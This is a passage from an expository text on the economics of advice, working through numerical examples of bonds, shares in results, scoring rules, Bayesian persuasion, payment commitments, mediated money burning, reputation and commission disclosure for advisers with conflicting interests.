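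If the actual commission is 0.31, an adviser charged 0.3 still gains 0.01 when the client acts, so advisers whose confidence is between 0.482 and 0.5 report 0.5. If the commission is 0.29, the adviser loses 0.01 when the client acts, so those with confidence just above 0.5 report slightly below 0.5. Boutilier shows that if the client knows each stake only to within a range of width δ, and deducts an amount within each range, the adviser can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. In the example only one decision pays a commission, so the most the adviser can gain is δ. With a range from 0.29 to 0.31, no report will be off by more than 0.026.

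These errors do little harm because they change only decisions where the client is nearly indifferent. At a commission of 0.31, they reduce her gain by about 0.0004, compared with 0.0125 when she charges nothing.

Getting the adviser to accept the rule is harder. With a weight of 30, an honest version B adviser pays an average of 5.6 per forecast, far more than the commission. The client could offer a fixed fee, which doesn't affect what the adviser reports. If the adviser agrees before looking at the project, a fee of 5.6 is enough, and the client recovers it on average if she receives the penalties. An adviser who already knows their confidence may refuse a fee below 7.5, the expected penalty at a confidence of 0.5. If the client offered 7.5 every time, she would pay on average 1.9 more than she collected, for advice worth only 0.1125 to her.

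Boutilier also describes a more generous rule that pays the adviser for any decision that goes against their interest. Here the client would pay 0.3 whenever she stayed out. The adviser would then earn the same whatever they reported, so they would have no reason to lie, but no reason to be honest either. The client would stay out of 62.5% of projects and so pay an average of 0.1875 per project, again more than the advice is worth. Boutilier concludes that a client should look for advisers whose interests are close to hers or whose stakes are small compared with her own.

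### Outcomes that appear only if the client acts

Often nobody learns how a rejected project would have turned out. If the client can apply the quadratic penalty only when she acts, an adviser can avoid it by discouraging her. Even at a confidence of 0.8, the highest in version B, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 4.8. The adviser would rather give up the 0.3 commission than face that penalty, and so would report a probability below 0.5 for every project.

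Adding a fee can't solve the general problem, because a score for accurate forecasts is higher for actions whose results are easy to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in *Decision Scoring Rules* that uses a reward version of the quadratic rule. Suppose the best action leads to one of four equally likely outcomes, while another action always leads to a bad one. An honest forecast scores 0.25 on average for the first action and 1 for the second, so the adviser recommends the second and correctly predicts the bad result.

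One solution is for the client to choose at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a method from Chen, Kash and colleagues, in which the client gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides the score by that chance. In version B, she might act on 1% of the projects the adviser advises against, and multiply the penalty by 100 when she does. The adviser's expected penalty would then be the same as if she always saw the outcome. But she would have to take some projects she expected to lose money on, and an adviser who said "40%" about one that succeeded would owe 1,080.

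Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes that the client ask several forecasters, act on the most favourable forecast, and pay each forecaster for doing better than the others. If an action's outcome is easy to predict, all the forecasters can predict it, so recommending that action gives none of them an advantage. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists further solutions, including scoring the forecast against a related outcome that the client will see regardless of her decision.

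### A share in the client's results

Oesterheld and Conitzer study a client who consults one adviser, always follows the recommendation and sees only the result of following it. The adviser has no commission and cares only about the average payment. The client wants the best recommendation and an honest forecast of its result. They prove that, apart from extreme cases, a payment rule that never rewards a worse recommendation can give the adviser a positive reason to be honest only about the result's average value to the client, not about its risk or the chance of a particular outcome.

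They also prove that every such rule amounts to giving or selling the adviser a share in the client's results. A fixed share is enough to get the best recommendation. To learn the expected value as well, the client can sell shares at a rising price. Suppose the price per full share starts at zero and rises in step with the adviser's stake, reaching 0.6 when the adviser owns 60% of the results. An adviser with a confidence of 0.8 expects the project to earn the client 0.6, so the adviser stops buying at 60%, and the client can infer the expected value from the size of the purchase. The adviser has paid 0.18 for a stake worth 0.36 on average. Buying 80% to make the project look better would cost 0.32 for a stake worth 0.48, which leaves a smaller profit.

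The share must never be negative, because an adviser who could bet against the project would profit from its failure and so might recommend a bad one.

The best bond in version B already works like a share in the client's results. With a commission of 0.3 and a bond of 0.6, the adviser ends up with 0.3 after a success, −0.3 after a failure and nothing if the client stays out. The client's results are 1, −1 and 0, so the adviser in effect holds 30% of them. A bond set by the earlier formula, c(G + L)/G, always gives the adviser a share of c/G.

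The two differ when success comes in different sizes. Suppose the client must choose between these projects:

| Project | Chance of success | Client's gain or loss | Average value to client | Adviser's average payoff with a bond of 0.6 | Adviser's average payoff with a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | +1 or −1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Ambitious | 50% | +3 or −1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 |

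The bond depends only on whether the project succeeds, so the adviser recommends the steady project. With the share, the adviser recommends the one worth more to the client.

A share is also safer to enlarge than a bond. Raising the bond from 0.6 to 1 made the adviser withhold every project with a confidence below 0.7, but a share of any size gives the right cutoff of 0.5, as long as the client also takes away the commission. If she adds a share without taking the commission away, some bias remains. Even with a full share, equal to her entire gain or loss, the adviser would recommend projects with a confidence as low as 0.35. A larger share also reduces the effect of a mistake about the size of the commission. If she charges the adviser 0.3 but the commission is really 0.31, the cutoff is 0.483 with a 30% share and 0.495 with a full one.

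A share works only if the client can measure her results in money and the adviser can pay part of any loss. A share also doesn't measure how much the advice helped. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when the client consults several advisers, one who tells her nothing new can earn as much as one who changes her mind, because both are paid according to how well the project is expected to do. They suggest setting the size of each adviser's share in advance, based on how much the client would pay for the information that adviser is likely to have.

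## Who makes the commitment, and when

An adviser who could choose the bond in version B would set it at 0.375, below the 0.6 that suits the client. The adviser earns less as the bond rises, and so wants the smallest bond at which the client still follows the advice. At 0.375, the cutoff is 0.2 and the client's average gain is zero.

| Who chooses | Bond | Share of projects recommended | Client's average gain | Adviser's average earnings |
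|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 0.375 | 75% | 0 | 0.084 |
| Client | 0.6 | 37.5% | 0.1125 | 0.034 |

A client who is indifferent might stay out, so a careful adviser would post slightly more than 0.375. If the adviser can pay forfeits to the client, a warranty of about 0.306 is enough to make her act. The adviser then recommends 98% of projects and earns 0.117 on average. The client still gains nothing, because the payouts only just cover her losses on the projects.

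In version A the two sides have no such disagreement. An adviser who knows the state never forfeits the bond, so any bond above 0.3 suits both equally well.

### Choosing the bond before or after seeing the project

The adviser in the table chooses the bond before looking at the project, so the client learns nothing about the project from the bond's size. If the adviser chooses the bond after looking, the choice is a signal.

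Suppose the client in version B expects a bond of 0.6. Advisers with a confidence above 0.5 post it, and the rest stay silent and earn nothing. If an adviser offers 0.375 instead, the client has to guess how confident that adviser is. An adviser with a confidence between 0.2 and 0.5 has nothing to lose by offering it and would profit if the client acted. A more confident adviser would save money if the client accepted the smaller bond, but would risk losing a commission that is certain with a bond of 0.6. The client therefore has reason to take the smaller bond as a sign of low confidence and refuse.

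A client who expected a bond of 1 could not hold advisers to it in this way. Advisers with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7 would stay silent at that bond, so one of them could offer 0.6 instead. Nobody with a confidence below 0.5 would profit from that offer, so the client should accept it. So a bond chosen after the adviser has seen the project can settle anywhere from 0.375 to 0.6. The argument requires demanding reasoning from the client, as Kartik warned about similar inferences from burned money. Still, it shows that an adviser who can fix the bond before seeing the project may get better terms than one who must choose it afterwards.

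### Committing to what the client will hear

The adviser can also make a commitment about information instead of money. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes influence through incentives, such as contingent payments, from influence through information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the standard model of influence through information. The sender, here the adviser, chooses in advance how to investigate the state of the world, and the receiver sees both the method and the result.

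"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth, when 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report everything the investigation finds. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them, so she convicts 60% of all defendants.

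The version A adviser can do the same by promising to recommend every good project and two out of every three bad ones. These are the 80% of projects that a calibrated adviser could describe as "50%". As in that case, the client follows the advice and gains nothing, while the adviser earns 0.24.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of this policy are general in cases like this one. First, when the client makes the decision the adviser likes least, which here is to stay out, she is certain that it is right. If the adviser had told her to stay out of some good projects, recommending them instead would have earned more commission and allowed the adviser to recommend more bad ones too. Second, when she invests, she is exactly indifferent between investing and staying out. Otherwise the adviser could have recommended a few more bad projects and she would still have invested.

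They also show how to find the best policy from a graph, which plots what the adviser earns against the client's belief that the project is good. In version A, the adviser earns 0 if the belief is below 0.5 and 0.3 if it is 0.5 or above. The adviser can replace the starting belief of 0.4 with any mixture of beliefs that averages 0.4. The most the adviser can earn is therefore the height, at 0.4, of the lowest line that never bends upwards and never passes below the graph. That line rises from 0 at a belief of 0 to 0.3 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at 0.4 is 0.24. Without payments to the client, no other form of communication can earn the adviser more.

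The promise must bind, because an adviser who finds a bad project that the promise requires them to reject would rather recommend it. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several settings with similar commitments. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. The outcome is the same without a promise to report the result if the receiver knows which test the adviser ran and the adviser can withhold the result but can't fake it.

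In more recent models, the sender can choose which of several results to disclose. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the receiver can still end up with the same beliefs as under full commitment, because she allows for the selection. The result is less favourable to the sender in Dai, Fudenberg and Pei's *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), where the sender announces one experiment and can then run others in private. No equilibrium gives this sender the full value of commitment if selective disclosure would help the sender and if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run.

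### When the client can only count recommendations

The version A promise has another weakness. It requires the adviser to pick at random which bad projects to recommend, so a client who acts on a bad one cannot tell whether the adviser broke the promise. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, in the prosecutor's case, commitment has value if and only if the best investigation is random.

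Over many projects, the client can at least count how often the adviser recommends one. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a disclosure policy credible if the adviser cannot gain by changing which projects get which messages while sending each message as often as before. Whether a policy is credible depends on which projects the adviser most wants the client to accept.

One of their examples is a used-car seller with 30% good cars and 70% bad ones. The seller gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one. The best policy under full commitment is the same as the prosecutor's. It passes every good car and three in seven of the bad ones, which is 60% of all cars. But if the seller fails all the good cars and passes an equal number of bad ones in their place, the pass rate is still 60% and the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.5. A buyer who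 sees only the pass rate should therefore not trust that the seller followed the original policy. No other policy leads to a sale either, because the seller would always gain by swapping good cars that buyers would accept for bad cars they would refuse.

A school that grades its students faces the same numbers but gains 2 when an employer hires an able student and 1 when an employer hires a less able one. The school would lose 1 each time it swapped an able graduate for a less able one. It therefore keeps to its grading policy, and employers who see only the grade distribution can rely on that policy.

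The version A adviser falls between the two. A flat commission pays the same whichever 80% of projects the adviser recommends, so the adviser cannot gain by changing which ones. Lin and Liu prove that every disclosure policy is credible for a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state. But this adviser wouldn't lose by cheating either. An adviser who didn't want to study the projects could recommend 80% of them at random, and a client who followed the advice would lose 0.16 on average.

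This problem would be solved if the adviser slightly disliked recommending bad projects. The client could then do better by setting the frequency herself. If she announced that she would act on no more than 40 recommendations in every 100 projects, the adviser would use them on the good projects, and over many projects she would gain about 0.4 per project instead of nothing.

### A bond that only the adviser can see

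An adviser who cannot commit to a disclosure policy may be able to get the same result by committing to payments. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies payments that advisers and clients promise before the adviser learns the state. These promises don't restrict what the adviser can say. A payment can depend on the client's decision and on the state, which somebody verifies afterwards. It goes either to the other party, as with a warranty, or to nobody, which affects the two of them as a bond would.

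In version A, the adviser needs a bond of 1 that is in force one time in three. A lottery decides whether it applies. The client knows the odds, but only the adviser sees the result before making a recommendation. If the bond is in force, the adviser recommends only good projects. Otherwise, the adviser recommends any project. The client therefore hears a recommendation for every good project and two-thirds of bad ones, as under Bayesian persuasion. She is willing to follow it, the adviser earns 0.24, and the adviser never forfeits the bond.

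The result depends on who knows whether the bond is in force.

| Who knows before the recommendation | What the adviser recommends | Client's average gain | Adviser's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the adviser | All good projects, two-thirds of bad ones | 0 | 0.24 |
| Both | Good projects when the bond is in force; the client ignores the rest | 0.133 | 0.04 |
| Neither | Good projects only | 0.4 | 0.12 |

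If neither side knows in advance when the bond applies, a bad recommendation costs the adviser a third of the bond on average, or 0.333, which is more than the commission. The bond then works like a random audit and gives the client everything an ordinary bond would. She should therefore ask both how large the bond is and whether the adviser can find out in advance when it applies.

The same method can imitate any disclosure policy. The adviser writes the policy as a lottery over simple rules, each naming one recommendation for each state. For each rule, the adviser promises to burn a large sum if the client's decision differs from the one the rule names. Once the lottery picks a rule, the adviser wants to follow it, and so never burns the money. Geffner proves that, in the best equilibrium, an adviser who can only burn money gets exactly the same payoff as under Bayesian persuasion.

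An adviser who can also pay the client sometimes earns even more. In version A, these payments help the adviser only if the commission is above 1. With a commission of 1.5, the persuasion policy would earn the adviser 1.2. Recommending every project and paying the client 0.2 each time she acts would earn 1.3, because the commission lost by turning down a bad project is more than the cost of compensating the client for it.

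The lottery also makes the adviser's problem easier to solve. Without it, the adviser must decide for each state whether to give way to the client entirely or not at all. With many states, this resembles packing a knapsack with items of different weights and values, and Geffner proves that it is as hard to compute. With a private lottery, the adviser can give way in a fraction of cases. When the client has only two possible decisions, the best lottery needs at most two payment schemes, which differ in a single state. The version A lottery has this form, since its two schemes differ only in what happens to a bad project.

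### What each side can secure alone

These results describe the best equilibrium for the adviser. Geffner also works out what each side is guaranteed in the worst one.

A client who makes promises on her own is guaranteed no more than she would get without advice, which is 0 in version A. Babbling remains possible whatever she promises, and her promises can only cost her money.

The adviser can secure a payoff by paying the client to make a particular decision. If the adviser promises her 0.2 whenever she acts, she breaks even on an average project. An indifferent client is assumed to do what the adviser prefers, so she acts, and the adviser keeps 0.1 of the commission. She learns nothing from any message, because the adviser always wants her to act. In general, the adviser can secure their combined payoff from the best fixed decision, minus what the client would get without advice. To rule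 out other equilibria, the adviser may also have to promise to burn money if the client decides differently.

Buying the decision guarantees the adviser 0.1 but conveys no information, while a bond can earn the adviser 0.12 and the client 0.4 if the client listens. Geffner's worst case gives full weight to babbling, even where a slight chance that the client will act would upset it, as it does with the bond. The worst case is therefore a cautious measure of what an adviser can expect.

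A client who hopes for a good equilibrium can reward honesty by promising the adviser 0.3 whenever she stays out of a project that turns out to be bad. The adviser then loses nothing by warning her, and she learns which projects are good. She gains 0.4 from them and pays 0.18 on average, so she keeps 0.22 and the adviser earns 0.3. She would much prefer the adviser to post a bond, which would deter bad recommendations without costing her anything. Her reward also requires someone to find out how the projects she turned down would have done.

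### When both sides make promises

More promises do not always help. Geffner gives an example in which two states are equally likely and the client either keeps a plan or changes it.

| State | Client keeps the plan | Client changes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | Adviser 4, client 4 | Adviser 0, client 0 |
| Second | Adviser 4, client 0 | Adviser 0, client 2 |

The adviser always wants the client to keep the plan, so the client learns nothing from the advice. Keeping the plan is worth 2 to her on average and changing it is worth 1, so she keeps it. The adviser gets 4 and she gets 2, a total of 6. No decision rule can produce a higher total, because in the second state the adviser gains more from the old plan than the client would gain from changing it.

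Now suppose both sides make promises at the same time. The adviser promises to burn 5 if the client keeps the plan in the second state, and the client promises to burn 12 in the same event. Both now want to change the plan in the second state, so the adviser reports the state truthfully and nobody burns anything. The adviser gets 2 on average and the client gets 3, so the total falls to 5.

The adviser would like to return to the original arrangement but cannot do so alone. Suppose that any change in the promises leads to babbling. If the adviser withdraws the promise, the client's own promise is still in force, so she would lose 4 on average by always keeping the plan. She would always change it, and the adviser would get nothing. Persuading her to keep it would require payments averaging at least 5, more than the 4 the adviser would gain. The client has no reason to withdraw her promise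 either, because babbling would give her at most 2.

In another equilibrium, neither side promises anything and the total is 6, so promises can lower the total but don't necessarily do so. The order in which the two sides make promises also matters.

| Who promises first | Lowest total in this example | Can the two sides always reach the highest total, in any game? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (simultaneous) | 5 or less | No |
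| Adviser | 6 | No |
| Client | 2 | Yes |

An adviser who commits first can secure the total from the best fixed decision, which is 6 here. The adviser pays the client for making that decision and promises to burn so much money after any other decision that the client would find it too expensive to change the adviser's mind with her own payments.

This protection doesn't ensure that the two sides use the adviser's information well. In another of Geffner's examples, the adviser and the client want opposite decisions in each of two equally likely states. The adviser gains 3 from their preferred decision, and the client gains 2 from hers. Always following the adviser's preference would produce a total of 3, but making the same decision in both states produces an average of only 2.5. Promises can't raise the total above 2.5, whether the two sides make them simultaneously or the adviser goes first.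 Neither side will accept the terms needed for the better outcome, because each can do well enough by making no promises.

When the client goes first, some equilibrium always reaches the highest total payoff. If this requires a plan with different decisions in different states, she promises to burn large sums after decisions the plan never uses, which makes settling for a fixed decision unattractive to the adviser. The adviser then promises to burn money after departures from the plan, which makes the recommendations believable, and payments between the two divide the gains. But the client's promises can also trap the adviser in a bad arrangement. In the example with the plan, the worst outcome gives the client 2 and the adviser nothing, and the rest of the value is lost.

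In version A, an honest recommendation produces 0.52 in total, with 0.4 from the client's projects and 0.12 in commission. If the client makes her promises first, the two sides could end up dividing the 0.52 in any way, or wasting some or all of it. Letting her go first is therefore most useful when something, such as custom or a trusted intermediary, helps them settle on a good equilibrium. These results also assume that both sides can promise sums of any size. In the example with the plan, the client promises to burn 12 although she can gain at most 4.

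### Paying for advice when nobody can verify the state

Geffner's payments require someone to verify the state afterwards. In *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, Krishna and Morgan (2008) rule this out. In their model, a client promises to pay for advice but keeps the right to decide, and the payment can depend only on what the adviser says or what the client decides. Investment banks have contracts of this kind, since their fees depend on the deal the chief executive chooses after hearing their advice.

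In the Crawford–Sobel model, the client can get complete honesty by paying the adviser less for higher claims. At x = 0.05, she could pay 0.1 for a claim of 0 and nothing for a claim of 1, with payments falling in a straight line in between. An adviser who reveals the state by burning money would instead burn nothing for a claim of 0 and 0.1 for a claim of 1, also on a straight line, so higher claims cost more rather than earn less.

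Complete honesty would cost the client 0.05 on average, but it would save her only the 0.016 she loses when unpaid advice tells her just which of three intervals the state lies in. Krishna and Morgan prove that the client can buy complete honesty, but that doing so is never her best contract. With equally likely states and squared losses, she should also pay nothing for vague advice. Under the best contract, she pays for exact reports of some states and relies on unpaid advice for the others.

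The following contract has that form, at x = 0.05:

| State | What the adviser reports | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.22 | The exact state | Falls from 0.0241 to 0.0021 |
| 0.22 to 0.28 | The interval | 0 |
| 0.28 to 0.54 | The interval | 0 |
| 0.54 to 1 | The interval | 0 |

When the state is 0.22, the adviser wants a decision of 0.27. Reporting the exact state leads to a decision of 0.22 and a loss of 0.0025, which the client's payment of 0.0021 reduces to 0.0004. Naming the next interval leads to a decision of 0.25 and the same loss of 0.0004. On average, the client pays 0.0029 and loses 0.0096 from vague reports, so her total loss is 0.0125, about a fifth less than with unpaid reports. The adviser's average loss also falls, from 0.018 to 0.009.

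The client stops paying for exact reports at 0.22 because extending them to slightly higher states would also require her to raise the payment for every lower state. Otherwise, advisers in those lower states would start to exaggerate. Krishna and Morgan find that contracts help most when the two sides' preferences differ moderately, because free talk already conveys a good deal when preferences are close, and exact reports cost too much when they are far apart.

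A client who could also commit to her decisions would use a different contract, one that partly aligns the adviser's interests with her own in every state instead of fully in some states and not at all in others. Paying for complete honesty would still never be best.

### Burning money through a mediator

An adviser on commission who burns money voluntarily has to burn the whole commission to be believed. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication*, show that the adviser can keep part of it by instructing a mediator, such as an automatic contract on a blockchain, how to respond to each report before learning the state. After learning the state, the adviser can still lie to the mediator. The mediator receives the report, sends the client a message and may visibly burn some of the adviser's money. The burning depends only on the report, so nobody has to check whether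 the advice was right.

In version A, suppose the mediator can burn up to 0.6 and follows these instructions:

- If the adviser reports a good project, the mediator says "act" three times in four and burns nothing. The fourth time, it says "certainly good" and burns 0.6.
- If the adviser reports a bad project, the mediator says "act" half the time and "stay out" the other half, and burns nothing.

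If the adviser reports truthfully, half of the projects in the "act" group are good, so the client is willing to act on them. She also acts on "certainly good". A report of a good project always earns the 0.3 commission but costs 0.15 in burned money on average, which leaves 0.15. A report of a bad project earns the commission half the time, which also averages 0.15, so the adviser has no reason to lie.

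The adviser loses money each time the mediator sends the "certainly good" message, but that message makes the "act" message believable by limiting the reward for reporting a good project. With a larger budget, the mediator can burn more money at a time but do so less often. The table applies Liu and Yu's formula to version A.

| Most the mediator can burn | How often a good report leads to burning | Client's average gain | Adviser's average earnings |
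|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Always | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 8% | 0.03 | 0.185 |
| No limit | Almost never | Almost 0 | Almost 0.2 |

In the first row, the adviser burns the whole commission for every good project, just as without a mediator. As the limit on burning rises, the adviser keeps more and the client learns less. An adviser who designs the arrangement would therefore choose a high limit, even though it looks like a harsher penalty.

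Even with no limit, the adviser earns less than the 0.24 available by committing to a disclosure policy. Liu and Yu conclude that burning raises the payoff of an adviser with known, state-independent preferences only when the adviser has an intermediate power to commit. An adviser who can commit fully to a disclosure policy does not need to burn anything.

The mediator must also know the commission exactly. In the example with a limit of 0.6, the adviser is indifferent between the two reports and tells the truth only because lying brings no gain. An adviser who actually earns 0.31 gains by always reporting a good project, and one who earns 0.29 gains by always reporting a bad one. The secret bond of 1 would work with any commission below 1, because somebody checks the state.

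## Advisers whose aims are unknown

In most of the examples so far, the client knows what the adviser stands to gain, but often she doesn't. She may then want to know both whether a particular recommendation is sound and whether the adviser shares her aims. With a bond, she can be assured that the recommendation is sound without learning anything about the adviser's aims, because an adviser who cares only about money will post the bond and behave well as long as doing so is profitable.

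Suppose half the advisers share the client's aims and recommend only good projects, while the other half care only about what they earn. All know the state, as in version A, and all post a bond of 10. An ordinary project pays a commission of 0.3, so nobody recommends a bad one. But about one project in a thousand is bad and would earn the adviser 50 if the client accepted it. An adviser who cares only about money recommends it, forfeits the bond of 10 and keeps 40.

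Until that project appears, both kinds of adviser recommend the same projects, so a client who has followed 500 sound recommendations still puts the chance that the adviser shares her aims at one half. Whether she should keep listening depends on how much she could lose on the rare project. Good advice on a thousand ordinary projects gains her about 400. If she could lose 100 on the rare project, her expected loss is 50, and the adviser is still worth having. If she could lose 1,000, her expected loss is 500, and she would do better without the adviser.

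The client might learn more about her adviser without the bond. An adviser who cared only about money, and only about the present project, would recommend every project. The first failure would expose this adviser, because an adviser who knows whether a project is good and shares the client's aims never recommends a bad one. Six projects in ten are bad, so ten projects would expose all but about one in ten thousand of these advisers. *Good Lies* (2019) finds a similar trade-off in a model of experts who care about their reputation. The client learns about the experts' ability but not their bias when they all tell the truth, and learns about both when some misreport. Misreporting can therefore leave her better off if she cares enough about future choices and biased experts tell most of the lies.

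However, an adviser who can wait for the 50 will not risk exposure for 0.3. Such an adviser would recommend only good projects even without a bond, to keep the client's trust until the rare project arrives.

### Reputation as a bond

The client's trust can itself act as a bond. Suppose she permanently stops listening to an adviser after one bad recommendation. An adviser who recommends only good projects earns an average of 0.12 per project. Recommending a bad project to gain 0.3 is therefore a mistake for an adviser who expects more than 2.5 further projects from her. If the gain is 50, the bad recommendation is worthwhile unless the adviser expects more than about 417 further projects.

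This kind of bond fails if both sides know which project will be the last and the client is certain that the adviser cares only about commission. On the last project, the adviser has no future work to protect and would recommend anything, so the client ignores the advice. The adviser then has nothing to lose on the project before that, so the client ignores that advice too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier project. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, noted that reputation does not appear in some games with a fixed number of rounds, although people plainly do build reputations. They reexamined one such game after adding a small amount of uncertainty about what the players want.

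If the client thinks there is a probability q that an adviser shares her aims, her average gain from following the adviser's recommendation on the last project is 0.4q − 0.2(1 − q), which is positive if q is above one-third. An adviser who cares only about commission therefore has a reason to appear to share her aims.

### Building credibility in order to spend it

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a client who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so advisers become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. This credibility can justify a long relationship without a binding contract. Sobel also describes when an adviser benefits from exploiting that reputation.

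Suppose there are two projects, q is one half, and the second project is twice as large as the first, so it pays a commission of 0.6. An adviser who cares only about commission and sees that the first project is bad can earn 0.3 by recommending it, but the client will then ignore the advice on the second. If the adviser stays silent instead, he keeps the client's trust and earns 0.6 by recommending the second project whatever its quality. The client therefore gets honest advice on the small project, but this adviser's advice on the large one is worthless.

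If q is only 0.2, the adviser has to earn the client's trust before exploiting it. Perfect behaviour on the first project would leave q at 0.2, so the client would ignore the advice on the second. In equilibrium, the adviser recommends half of the bad first projects. Silence is then some evidence of good intentions and raises q to one-third. At that level the client is indifferent between following the next recommendation and ignoring it, and she follows it half the time. The adviser is indifferent too, because an even chance of 0.6 later is worth the same as 0.3 now. The client would have ignored this adviser on a single project, but here she follows the first recommendation and gains 0.16 on average. She follows the first recommendation whenever q is above one-ninth.

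In the laboratory, many clients fail to expect that an adviser who has been truthful will lie when it matters most. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), advisers reported the state in each of twenty periods, one of which counted for more than the others. After each period, clients learned whether the adviser had lied. Some advisers were computers that always told the truth, and the rest were people who gained when clients decided wrongly. About a quarter of the time, the human advisers told the truth until the important period and then lied. This strategy earned them more than any other observed, because most clients showed no caution in the important period if they had not yet caught a lie.

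These advisers make up more than a quarter of those with a perfect record. If one adviser in five were a computer and a quarter of the others followed this tactic, clients would meet as many advisers planning to betray them as truthful computers among those who had never lied. Ettinger and Jehiel found that the standard theory of fully rational players did not fit this behaviour, and that a model in which three-quarters of people reason coarsely about one another fitted better.

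### Advisers who mislead a market

Sobel's adviser knows the state, so a client who later learns the state can recognise a lie. An adviser with imperfect evidence can blame a wrong report on bad luck. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to such advisers and applies it to company insiders and market gurus. An insider who spreads false bad news about a company can then buy its shares cheaply. Because inside information is noisy, the public has trouble telling whether an announcement was honest, so an opportunist can move prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

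Suppose an honest guru's evidence is right 80% of the time. An opportunist with equally good evidence who reverses a quarter of their forecasts is right 65% of the time. Over twenty forecasts, the honest guru gets about 16 right and the opportunist about 13. An honest guru would get 13 or fewer right in about 9% of such records. An investor who began with even odds and saw 13 correct forecasts would put the chance that the guru is an opportunist at 77%. If the evidence were always right, a single wrong forecast would reveal an opportunist.

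The opportunist alternates between building a reputation with true reports and exploiting it with false ones. One report barely changes a very good or very bad reputation, so an adviser with either has less reason to tell the truth than one whose clients are still undecided. Benabou and Laroque conclude that limits on trading by insiders may be needed to keep prices informative where people cannot easily verify truthfulness. Such limits reduce the gain from lying, which helps when the loss of reputation is too small or slow to deter it.

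### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

Concern for reputation can also distort what advisers say, even when they share the client's aims. They may withhold risky advice for fear of looking incompetent, as discussed earlier. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied advisers who fear looking biased, but only because they want clients to listen to them later.

In one of his settings, an investor decides how much to put into a risky asset, and her adviser may be trying to sell off surplus stock. Suppose the asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser's evidence is right 75% of the time. Half of advisers want what the investor wants, and the others always want her to invest more. She hears "buy" or "avoid", invests an amount equal to the probability that the asset will do well, and then sees how it did. The same adviser later advises her on a second asset.

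If both decisions matter equally to biased advisers, they always say "buy". When unbiased advisers report their evidence honestly, the investor draws these conclusions:

| Advice | How the asset did | Chance that the adviser is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | – | 50% |
| "Avoid" | Well or badly | 100% |
| "Buy" | Well | 43% |
| "Buy" | Badly | 20% |

An adviser who says "buy" loses reputation even when the advice is right, so unbiased advisers with favourable evidence are tempted to say "avoid". In this example, that lie would raise the investor's expected squared error on the present decision by 0.222. It would lower her expected squared error on the next decision by 0.0186, because she would then trust the adviser completely. An unbiased adviser shares her losses, and so is honest unless the next decision matters more than about 12 times as much as this one.

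Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the adviser conveys no information about the earlier one. As more unbiased advisers falsely say "avoid", it carries less information and does less immediate harm, so lying becomes more attractive. Meanwhile, "buy" becomes stronger evidence of bias, and eventually biased advisers have no reason to say it either. All the advice is then uninformative, although half of the advisers want exactly what the investor wants. A bond forfeited after failed "buy" recommendations would restrain the biased advisers, but it would also give the unbiased ones another reason to say "avoid".

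Concern for reputation also has benefits, because biased advisers may give less biased advice and the client learns whom to trust. In the example, when unbiased advisers report honestly, the investor learns something about her adviser, and her average error on the second decision falls from 0.229 to 0.225. If the advisers babble instead, she learns nothing about them, and her error on the first decision rises from 0.229 to 0.25. But Morris shows that honest reporting can fail even when the relationship never ends and the unbiased adviser is very patient.

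The result depends on the kind of bias the client fears. In Sobel and in Benabou and Laroque, biased advisers want the opposite of what the client wants in every state. Neither answer is therefore suspicious in itself, and unbiased advisers can be honest without losing reputation. Advisers can also remain honest if their evidence is perfect and the future matters enough, or if they can later prove what the evidence was. An adviser who likes telling the truth is more likely to remain honest.

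### Telling the client what the adviser earns

Regulators often require advisers to disclose their commissions. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, shows that this requirement can leave the client with less information about the product. In her main model, the adviser commits in advance to a rule about which evidence to disclose, and can withhold evidence but not fake it.

For example, half of all products might be worth 1 to the buyer and the rest nothing. Independently of value, half earn the seller 3 per sale and the rest earn 1. The buyer always buys a product she knows is worth 1, never buys one she knows is worthless, and buys 55% of the time if she knows nothing. The seller can reveal which high-profit products are good and which low-profit products are worthless, and otherwise stay silent. Silence then leaves the buyer's estimate of a product's value at one half, because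 it covers equal numbers of good and worthless products. This rule steers buyers toward the high-profit products and earns the seller 1.3 on average, compared with 1.1 from disclosing nothing.

If the buyer can see the profit on each product, the seller can no longer steer her in this way. The seller would make a sale 50% of the time by disclosing everything and 55% of the time by disclosing nothing, so the seller does best to disclose nothing. The buyer then knows the seller's motive but loses the evidence about the product. This happens when the buyer's uncertainty about the product raises average sales. If that uncertainty lowers them, letting her see the profits leads the seller to disclose more.

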